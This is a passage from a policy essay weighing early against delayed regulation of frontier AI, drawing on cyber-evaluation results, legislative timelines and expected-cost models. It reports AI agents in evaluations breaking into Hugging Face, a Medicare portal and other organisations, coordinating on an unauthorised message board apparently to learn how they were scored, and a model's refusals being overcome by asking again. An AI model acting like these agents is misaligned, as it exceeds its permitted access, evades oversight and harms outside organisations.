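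Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps of a simulation called The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, averaged 22 steps and became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. A stronger version that AISI tested later finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5, from a rival company, finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

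Anyone following these results could have predicted a complete attack, though only about two months passed between a model that completed half the steps and one that completed them all. Longer trends also suggested that a complete attack was coming. No model could solve AISI's expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview solved 73% of them.

The simulations may exaggerate the danger. They start after the attacker has gained access to the network, no one defends it, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system, and it plans to add defenders to future tests. A legislature that treated a completed simulation as proof of catastrophic ability would have risked a false alarm. But the result was an accurate warning that stronger abilities might be close. Four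 months after a model first completed a simulated attack in AISI's tests, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level, and within another month it concluded that Astra had.

OpenAI made that first statement before it released the model, without waiting for proof. The danger was therefore detected in time for misuse by the public, but too late for harm from internal use, because the break-ins at Medicare and Hugging Face had already happened.

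### Which thresholds give warning

Tests have given the best warning of dangerous capabilities where testers can stage the harm safely, score the result with software and give credit for partial success. Cyberattacks meet all three conditions. Biological weapons meet none of them fully, because nobody can run the real test, the substitute tests need people and laboratories, and a participant who completes most of the steps may still produce nothing.

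| Threshold or danger | What testers have to go on | Warning so far |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a weakly defended network | Steps completed in a simulation | Clear, about two months from half an attack to a whole one |
| Attack on well-protected systems | Expert-led searches for real flaws; simulations with defenders still to come | Before public release, by some weeks |
| Help for novices with biological weapons | Quick tests that models now pass; slow laboratory trials | Ambiguous |
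| Automation of AI research | Software tasks that are too short and open to cheating | Weak, with estimates from 11 to more than 270 hours |
| Unauthorised actions by internal agents | The developer's own records, if someone searches them | None before the first break-ins |

None of these measurements helps much against theft of a model's weights. A developer that waits for test results before protecting the weights leaves them exposed during testing, so developers have to base security on a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

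Premise 3 is therefore partly true, and how far a legislature can rely on it depends on the proof it requires. A legislature that will act once a developer can no longer show that a model is safe already has its warning for both cyberattack and biology. If the legislature requires a demonstration of danger, Astra comes close to providing one for cyberattack. For biology, the trials may never be quick or large enough to provide one, and the first clear demonstration could be an attack.

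## Whether lawmakers can act in the time that remains

Premise 4 is that lawmakers can act between the first signs of danger and the harm. For misuse by the public, much of that time is gone once someone publishes an open-weight model with the same dangerous ability, because no law can recall the copies. For harm by thieves or by a developer's own agents, the time may be even shorter. OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal before anyone outside the company knew of the danger.

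### How long a dangerous ability stays contained

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability, was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of around three months.

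Open-weight models seem to lag further behind at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives July 2026 results for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On short hacking exercises, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. In a long simulated attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 7 months in October 2026, based on the newer GLM-5.3. The two organisations use different tests, so Epoch AI's higher figure does not mean that the lag grew between July and October.

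AISI's comparison has one major limitation. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026 and earlier, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever seen. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight developers will repeat those jumps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July. However, AISI thinks its method slightly understates what open-weight models can do, because it did not try to get their best performance.

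OpenAI began releasing Astra in September 2026. If the lag on hacking stays at 4 to 7 months, somebody will publish an equally capable model roughly between January and April 2027. Attackers can already do a good deal with weaker models. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, as Astra did, because the fix reveals where the flaw is.

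Open-weight models also make attacks cheaper. AISI paid about $85 for each full-length attempt at a simulated attack with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It estimated the cost at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. V4-Pro sometimes refused to help, but AISI overcame the refusals by asking again.

AISI describes the lag of 4 to 7 months as "preparation time" for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything comparable. A security team can do a lot in that time, but few legislatures have passed a frontier AI law and brought it into effect that quickly.

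### How long a law takes

In the table, lead time runs from the day a bill was introduced to the day its duties for frontier developers applied or will apply.

| Law | Introduced | Signed | Duties apply | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | 51 months |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
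| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |

The EU figure is partly unfair. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 prompted the chapter on general-purpose models, and the duties in that chapter began about 32 months later, in August 2025. But the European Commission could not fine developers under it until August 2026.

California's 12 months understates how long the state took, because SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt. He introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, almost 23 months before California had a frontier law in force. A legislature that waits for evidence should allow time for its first bill to fail.

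New York's legislature took only three months to pass its bill. The governor then took six months to sign it, and developers got another year to prepare. Illinois's SB 315 will also take effect at the start of 2027. A document from a congresswoman's office listed an Illinois frontier AI law in June 2026, so developers there will have had at least six months' notice.

Even 12 months is about two to three times as long as the lag on hacking. Legislators could shorten that time, because they choose when a law takes effect and a duty to report incidents needs less preparation than a duty to hire auditors. The EU took eight months to propose and pass the amendments that postponed its high-risk rules, though those amendments relaxed duties in an existing statute. Ball's example of speed was the pandemic, when the federal government acted within weeks, but many of the emergency powers it used came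 from statutes Congress had passed years before.

A law passed after an open-weight model matches Astra would still apply to the next, more capable generation. But the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and California and federal laws have limited power over what those companies publish. American law can more easily make American developers protect their weights, report incidents and give defenders early access. These measures help most before a comparable open-weight model appears.

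### How far models advance while a bill is pending

The time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, gives a rough idea of how much models could improve during a year's delay. In January 2026, METR estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. For hacking tasks, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months the following February. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether a new, faster trend had begun.

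METR published a further update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that The Information, citing this update, reported that task length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That figure is third-hand, but four months is a reasonable round number.

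If task length doubles every four months, it doubles 3 times over a law's 12-month lead time, growing by a factor of 8. Over an 18-month lead time, it doubles 4.5 times and grows by a factor of about 23.

| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 18 months | Growth in 22 months, as in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 4.8 times | 6.7 times |
| 4.7 months | 6 times | 14 times | 26 times |
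| 4 months | 8 times | 23 times | 45 times |
| 89 days | 17 times | 71 times | About 180 times |

Small differences in the doubling time greatly change how much growth to expect. Between November and February, AISI revised its estimate from 8 months to 4.7, which triples the expected growth over 18 months.

This does not mean that models become 23 times as dangerous. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that they have clear instructions and results a computer can score. Models do worse on messier work. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, so an employee who knew the code would often need less time. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks that take a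 person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that such charts overstate both what models can do in practice and how fast they are improving. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research work. The length of task that models could handle in that work at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If he is right, legislators have more time than the table suggests.

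But his objection is weaker for hacking, where success is as easy to recognise as in METR's tests, than for research, where someone has to judge the result. For biological weapons, task length is a poor guide for another reason. A model could take only a few minutes to give a would-be attacker the one piece of advice he lacks, and its time horizon would not measure that. Danger may also rise in steps, so an eightfold increase in task length could leave a model just short of a dangerous threshold or take it past several.

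### Policy windows and the drug law of 1938

Strong evidence is not always enough to make legislators act. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why Congress takes up some problems and ignores others for years. He described three "streams" that develop largely separately: problems, which come to notice through a crisis or a worrying statistic; policies, which specialists draft and revise, often long before anyone wants them; and politics, which changes with elections and the public mood. When the three come together, a "policy window" opens, and people who have been promoting a proposal can present it as the answer to a current problem. The window may soon close, because attention shifts or sympathetic officials leave office.

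In Kingdon's account, evidence that a model is dangerous supplies only the problem. It may come when no workable bill exists or when the people in power oppose regulation. The account also suggests that waiting to enact a law is quite different from waiting to draft one, because anyone who starts drafting after the policy window opens may finish too late.

The American drug law of 1938 is a good example. A bill to replace the weak statute of 1906 had been before Congress in various forms since June 1933, and manufacturers had fought it. In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had checked the flavour and appearance but had not tested for toxicity, which the law did not require. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration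 could seize the product only because the company had labelled it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, when it contained none.

President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths. The act required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, and that requirement took effect at once.

Ball could fairly cite this case in support of his argument. Congress acted quickly once the danger was plain, and legislators strengthened the law's drug provisions in response to the disaster. But more than 100 people had died by then, and Congress could move that fast because a bill had been pending for more than four years. Inspectors also traced and recovered most of the unsold elixir, which they could not have done with published model weights. An engineered disease could kill far more people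 before Congress had time to vote.

### Anthropic's warning and the fight over state laws

On 31 October 2024, a month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months. A year earlier, the company had warned that models might pose real risks in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons within two to three years. It now thought those risks were substantially closer, partly because models had improved at programming. The share of problems they solved on SWE-bench, a test made from real software faults, had risen from 1.96% to 49% in a year.

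Ball expected a later law to be more precise, but Anthropic expected delay to produce "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that hampered progress and failed to prevent catastrophes. As in its letters on SB 1047, Anthropic wanted companies to be required to publish their safety frameworks, and it was willing to rely on the states because it doubted that Congress would act in time.

The eighteen months ended in April 2026. By then SB 53 was in force in California. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models applied, but the Commission could not yet impose fines. New York had enacted a law that would not take effect for another eight months, and Congress had passed nothing. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made their jumps in hacking ability that same month. Anthropic's forecast was quite accurate for hacking, though Anthropic built one of the two models and so was partly predicting its own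 work.

Amodei has since accepted much of the case for waiting in 2023 and 2024. He wrote that nobody knew then exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so laws written in advance ran a high risk of being ineffective. If 2024 was too early to write a good law and April 2026 was the deadline for having one, as the October warning implied, legislators had less time than New York needed.

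Some federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. It would also have replaced the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal duties, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

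Supporters of the draft could argue that one federal standard would protect everyone, including people in states with no frontier law. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor into a "federal ceiling" and leave states unable to deal with new harms. In a policy document, Anthropic opposed overriding state law unless Congress first enacted rules at least as strong as the strictest measures the company proposed.

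The order of events is crucial for premise 4. California and New York have acted much faster than Congress, so banning state laws without federal rules to replace them would stop the lawmakers most likely to act in time. A ban with federal duties attached would do less damage, but it would still prevent states from responding to dangers Congress had overlooked.

### The breaches of 2026

The events of 2026 have come closest so far to testing Ball's claim that governments would not stay indifferent during the 6 to 18 months in which models might become dangerous.

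Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. It seems they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

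On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. In September the Australian government announced the Medicare break-in, and OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites. No one is known to have died or been seriously injured in any of these cases. But in each one a leading developer lost control of what its models did to outsiders, something legislators in 2024 could still call speculative.

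Open-weight models also helped defenders. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, while under attack, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic quoted in the article thought this benefit was overstated, because hospitals can't change tactics within a week as a ransomware gang can.

### How governments responded

The White House acted first. In early June, about two months after the jumps in hacking ability and before the break-in at Hugging Face, President Trump signed an executive order that set up federal reviews of new frontier models. Roll Call describes the reviews as voluntary, and The Next Web says they reportedly do not cover open-weight models so far. At the end of September, the White House and six companies agreed to the Accord on Super Intelligence, which no one can enforce.

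Members of Congress introduced bills with aims ranging from imposing safety duties to banning superintelligence. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties for the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte had introduced that summer. Lau and colleagues report that by November Trahan was reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws. More than two dozen members of the House had joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and advise Congress quickly after incidents.

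Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 3 November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House. Democrats also took full control of six more state governments, and Lau and colleagues thought the states might move faster than Congress.

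In Kingdon's terms, this looks like an open window. The breaches supplied the problem, several bills were ready and the election changed the politics. But lawmakers may not use it to pass a frontier safety law. The pollsters had asked about AI and data centres together, and voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits and related electricity costs. For much of November, a spying scandal around Nvidia's chief executive drew attention to chip exports, and members tried to add export controls to the annual defence bill. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' powers.

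By the start of December, Congress had not turned any of the frontier safety bills into law.

One can read this record as a response under way. As Ball predicted, governments were not indifferent. Only eight months had passed since a model first completed AISI's simulated attack, and 18 months remained until October 2027. The breaches had done little damage, so the White House had no reason to seize a laboratory's computers, which Ball thought it could do. A government that responds to a small harm with voluntary reviews may still issue orders after a large one. OpenAI had also slowed its work, which gave legislators a little more time.

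The other reading is that the response came too late to bind anyone. In the months when OpenAI's agents broke into other people's systems and Astra reached the Critical level, Washington added no enforceable safety duty for frontier developers. The duties that did apply came from the EU and California, which had passed their laws before OpenAI rated any model even High for hacking. If they had waited for the demonstration that Ball wanted, developers would have faced no binding frontier rules in either place when the breaches began.

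For hacking, the second reading fits the evidence better. Ball was right that governments would take notice, but his argument depends on them passing a law, and so far they have produced only promises and drafts. The argument has hardly been tested for biological weapons, because there has been no public event as clear as the break-in at Hugging Face.

The new Congress is unlikely to pass a federal law quickly. Bills that have not passed by early January 2027 expire, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Democrats have fewer than the 60 senators needed to end debate on most bills, and far fewer than the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto, so they will need Republican votes and, in practice, the president's signature. If Congress nevertheless matched California's 12 months, federal duties would begin in January 2028. That would be 21 months after a model first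 completed the simulated attack and, if the lag holds, at least nine months after anyone could download a model as capable as Astra.

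## When waiting is worth its price

A legislature with little warning and slow procedures may still be right to wait if the only law it could pass early would be expensive and nearly useless. Anyone deciding whether to wait therefore has to weigh the argument's premises against one another.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice between acting early and waiting the "evidence dilemma". AI abilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. More time doesn't guarantee better evidence, because the report found that reliable testing before release had become harder over the previous year. The report drew on more than 100 experts, but it makes no policy recommendations and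 doesn't estimate which mistake is worse.

### Option value and two kinds of irreversibility

Someone who makes an irreversible choice gives up the chance to make a better one later. Economists call the value of that chance option value, because it resembles a financial option, the right to buy something later at a price fixed now. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed an early version in 1974 for environmental decisions, such as whether to build on wild land that nobody could restore. *Metis AI* (2026) summarises their result as showing that keeping the ability to act differently has a positive value when harm is irreversible and new information is coming. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis underrates this value because it treats the decision as a single calculation.

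Later economists applied the idea to business investment. A firm that can't recover the cost of a factory should want more than a small expected profit before building it, because it could wait and see how the market develops. Supporters of waiting can make the same argument about a law, because companies can't recover what they spend on compliance and governments seldom close agencies.

But in Arrow and Fisher's problem the damage was irreversible, so option value was a reason to protect the land. The economist Robert Pindyck pointed out in 2000 that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility: a rule has sunk costs, which favour waiting, and pollution may do permanent harm, which favours acting early. Christian Gollier and Nicolas Treich used similar reasoning in 2003 to give the precautionary principle an economic basis, arguing that acting before the evidence is complete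 can keep more options open. Published model weights and an engineered pandemic are both hard to reverse, so someone who cites option value in favour of delay has counted the sunk costs of a rule but not the lasting harm that early action might prevent.

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends partly on how fast knowledge and risk grow. In an exercise on climate policy, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes that waiting can be best when scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while early action is better when learning is slow and dangerous tipping points may come soon. Biological risk from AI looks more like the second case, because laboratory studies lag behind new models.

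Delay also isn't always an option in the economic sense. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how firms adopt AI, repeats a warning from earlier research that a real option needs a credible right to act later, a limit on losses in the meantime, and a meaningful decision still to make. A state that waits could lose its right to act if Congress overrides state law. If a catastrophe happened during the wait, the losses would have no tolerable limit. And once someone has published a dangerous model, lawmakers have much less left to decide.

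### The calculation

A short calculation can combine the premises by comparing two options, passing a rule now or waiting for signs of danger and then trying to pass a better one. The values in the table are invented, and the costs could be in any unit, such as billions of dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the next models are dangerous | 0.1 |
| L | Loss if they are and no rule is in force | 1,000 |
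| c | Cost of having a rule in force | 5 |
| e | Share of the loss that an early rule prevents | 0.4 |
| f | Share of the loss that a later, better-informed rule prevents | 0.8 |
| d | Chance that someone detects the danger in time | 0.7 |
| r | Chance that lawmakers then act in time | 0.6 |
| q | Chance of both, d × r | 0.42 |

Acting now costs c whether or not the danger is real. If it is real, the public also suffers the part of the loss that the early rule fails to prevent. The expected cost is

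c + p(1 − e)L

Waiting costs nothing if the next models are harmless. If they are dangerous, there is a chance q that lawmakers pass the better rule in time, so the public pays for that rule and suffers what it fails to prevent. Otherwise the public suffers the whole loss. The expected cost is

p[q(c + (1 − f)L) + (1 − q)L]

Subtracting one from the other shows that waiting is cheaper when

pL(e − qf) < c(1 − pq)

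The right-hand side is the expected saving on the cost of rules from waiting. The left-hand side is the expected extra harm from waiting, which depends on the difference between e, the protection from a mediocre rule that is certain to be in force, and qf, the protection from a good rule multiplied by the chance that it arrives in time.

With the invented values, acting has an expected loss of 5 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 65. Waiting has an expected loss of 0.1 × (0.42 × 205 + 0.58 × 1,000), or about 66.6. The loss from acting is slightly lower, even though the early rule is only half as good as the later one and the next models are probably harmless. The two losses are equal when q is about 0.44. If detection and response were both certain, the expected loss from waiting would be only 20.5, so the option to wait would be worth 44.5, compared with about −1.6 when q is 0.42.

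Since q is a product, better tests can't make up for a legislature that doesn't respond. Even if testers were certain to detect the danger in time, waiting would be justified only if lawmakers had at least a 44% chance of acting in time. The record of tests and legislatures so far makes it hard to argue for a high q for either hacking or biological weapons.

The strongest defence of waiting is that e is very low. If an early rule prevented only 10% of the loss, waiting would be better whenever q was above about 0.06. If an early rule were as good as a later one, waiting would be better only if q was above 0.94. Ball's complaint about SB 1047 implies that e is close to zero. That is more plausible for rules that require tests than for rules that require security against theft.

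The size of the catastrophe matters less than one might expect.

| Loss, L | Waiting is cheaper if q is above |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0 (always) |
| 200 | 0.19 |
| 500 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 0.49 |
| Without limit | 0.50 |

When the loss is small, the cost of the rule outweighs its benefit, so waiting is better even with no chance of a timely response. As L grows, c becomes negligible, and in the limit waiting is better when q is greater than e/f, here 0.5. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone can therefore still favour waiting if they expect a much better rule and trust that it will arrive in time. It also follows that an opponent of early rules who grants that the loss could be enormous can't rely on the cost of those rules as an argument.

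### Rules that can be amended

The calculation treats an early rule as final, which biases the result towards waiting. A legislature that passes a mediocre rule can usually improve it when better evidence arrives. If an amendment adds 5 to the cost and has the same 42% chance of arriving in time, the expected cost of acting falls from 65 to about 48, compared with 66.6 for waiting.

An early rule that can be improved may be the better choice even when conditions favour delay. Suppose q is 0.7. The loss from waiting is then about 44, compared with 65 for an early rule that nobody can change. But if the early rule also has a 70% chance of timely improvement, the loss from acting early falls to about 37. An existing law might make improvement less likely, for instance by creating the false sense of security that Newsom feared. On these numbers, the early rule is still better if its chance of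 timely improvement is above about 52%.

Some rules can also improve the evidence. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* compares immediate deployment and waiting with a third choice, in which a firm pays for a small trial to learn more before it commits. A duty to report test results and incidents could help a legislature learn in the same way. Suppose this duty costs 1, prevents no harm itself, and raises the chance of detection from 0.7 to 0.9. The expected cost of waiting for the main rule then falls from 66.6 to about 58, including the cost of the reports. The gain disappears if lawmakers ignore the reports, because a higher d is worth nothing when r is zero.

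### What economists find for AI

Most economists who study this problem ask how fast society should adopt AI, rather than when it should regulate. Their answers depend on how people learn about the danger.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose sectors can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Society learns about this risk simply by seeing whether a disaster happens as time passes. In the model, sectors should adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where it could do the least damage, and speed up as society grows more confident that it is safe.

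In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if so, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the chance that it is still to come falls to about 8%. They assume that damage in an affected sector would be one to five times its output, and that half the sectors using the technology couldn't stop using it. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%.

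Faster growth makes the technology more attractive, but it can also justify slower adoption, as in the second figure. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes the distant future so rich that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. The result holds only when the possible damage is large, and faster growth can justify faster adoption when the damage is small.

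This argument supports delaying adoption of the technology rather than its regulation. Unregulated companies would adopt it too quickly because others would bear part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore recommend taxing its use, or banning it in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. In their account, option value supports an early binding rule because slower adoption gives society time to learn, and a legislature that postpones regulation loses that time.

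Their long timetable depends on the assumption that people can learn about a technology's harms without using it. Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* and contrasts it with "learning by doing", in which people discover harms only by using the technology. If adoption is reversible, learning by doing is a reason to adopt faster.

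Suppose that a use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but also does damage of 4 in each period if it is harmful. If the first period reveals nothing about whether it is harmful, it is worth adopting only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If full use in the first period reveals whether it is harmful, and a regulator can then stop it, it is worth adopting if the chance of harm is below 40%. At 40%, the expected loss of 0.6 in the first period equals the expected gain in the second.

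Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, someone who would otherwise have adopted AI fully should hold back and watch, while someone who would have rejected it may have reason to try a little. With lab learning, irreversibility can only slow adoption or leave it unchanged.

Gans's argument fits some AI risks well. OpenAI learned what its agents would do to outsiders because it was running them, and the damage was small enough to repair. But Gans wrote mainly about harms with precedents in earlier computing, such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. It would be reckless to learn by doing whether a model can help a novice start a pandemic, since the first clear evidence might be the pandemic itself. For such dangers, society has to rely on lab learning, however slow it is.

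Real regulators learn in both ways and don't know in advance how quickly they will learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, look for a policy that does as well as possible if learning goes badly. They propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how fast the technology can expand, which the regulator changes as evidence comes in. The regulator wouldn't need to bind itself to this policy in advance, because it would have no reason to abandon it later.

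Time is worth little, though, if nobody uses it to reduce the danger. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a developer that has to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without falling more than 12 months behind its normal schedule. In his scenario, the most advanced model would carry about 57 times the allowed risk without further safety research. Getting it under the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months, even with all the developer's computing devoted to safety. The deadline allows 30 months in total, so no policy could meet both limits if safety research were less than 57% as productive as he assumes.

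One policy that does so leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. The 75% is an illustrative judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures show how the quantities depend on one another and are not predictions. Gan's main point, that a regulator has to set the limits before anyone knows how productive safety research is, doesn't depend on them. Supporters of waiting make a similar bet when they assume f will be well above e, because a later rule will be better only if somebody has learned which safeguards work.

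### Deciding without reliable probabilities

The calculation needs a value for p, and nobody has a good estimate. Some lawyers respond with maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that maximin suits technologies with a nontrivial but unmeasurable risk of catastrophe, so meaningful regulation of AI is better than a "wait-and-see approach". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle, which can justify regulation without conclusive evidence. Sunstein adds that governments should choose the cheapest effective methods.

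With the invented values, the worst outcome of acting is a dangerous model under a mediocre rule, a loss of 605. The worst outcome of waiting is a loss of 1,000. Maximin therefore favours acting, and would still do so if the rule cost almost 400. That holds even if the chance of danger were one in a million, when the rule's expected benefit would be only 0.0004. Tokson avoids this by applying maximin only to "nontrivial" risks, but a regulator then needs at least a rough idea of the probability of danger to know whether maximin applies.

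The maximin choice also depends on what the early rule does in the worst case. The figure of 605 assumes the rule reliably prevents 40% of the loss. If it instead had a 40% chance of preventing all of the loss and a 60% chance of preventing none, the worst outcome of acting would be 1,005, slightly worse than waiting. And if Howard is right that strict rules could concentrate power permanently in a few companies, the worst outcome of acting would also be catastrophic.

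The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor object to any use of such risk estimates in policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, but human extinction caused by AI has no close precedent. The second is to calculate from a trusted theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, which varies widely among forecasters. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the skilled general forecasters put it close to zero.

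A good record in other subjects also can't show which forecasters to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1%, and so greatly overstates very rare dangers. Under a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart. They also warn against reasoning like Pascal's wager, in which a large enough imagined loss justifies any policy, however unlikely the loss is. A government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a guess counts as one.

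Tokson replied that this standard would invalidate a great many existing laws, since governments also act on uncertain estimates of climate change and pandemics. He thought forecasters could break the risk into steps with partial precedents, such as AI systems that outperform people at particular tasks, systems that pursue the wrong goal, and species driven to extinction by more capable ones. These precedents show that each step is possible, but they don't narrow an estimate much. He also cited a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more, though the median AI expert in the 2022 tournament said 3%.

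The objection is strongest against estimates of extinction. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because break-ins are common enough for analysts to collect statistics on them. The importance of uncertainty about p also depends on q. With the invented values, waiting is better for every p once q reaches 0.5, so a government with good detection and quick lawmakers doesn't need to forecast p. Below that level, a smaller risk is enough to justify an early rule as a timely response becomes less likely. If q is 0.42, waiting is better only when p is below about 7.6%, and if q is 0.1, only when p is below about 1.6%.

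Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes replacing the single probability with two numbers. *Belief* measures the evidence that something will happen, and *plausibility* is one minus the evidence that it won't. In his example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Your belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because one side certainly has a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might have stars too. The gap between the two numbers measures your ignorance.

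An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might have solid evidence for that figure or, as Lohn shows, almost no evidence either way, with a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%. In the second case, a legislator who asks for proof of danger will look at belief and wait, while one who asks for proof of safety will look at plausibility and act. The two may agree on all the evidence and differ only about who carries the burden of proof, as Ball and the supporters of SB 1047 did.

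Narayanan and Kapoor put that burden on anyone who wants to restrict AI development. They still recommend policies that are on balance helpful "even if the risk is negligible". One reader replied that, under uncertainty, policies should also help if the risk is high. The reporting duty in the earlier example comes close to satisfying both conditions. Earlier detection of catastrophic danger is enough to justify the duty if p is above about 1%. Below that, the duty would have to be justified by its help with smaller harms, for instance if it let a government learn within days that an AI agent had broken into its health statistics.

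## Whether the argument can justify waiting forever

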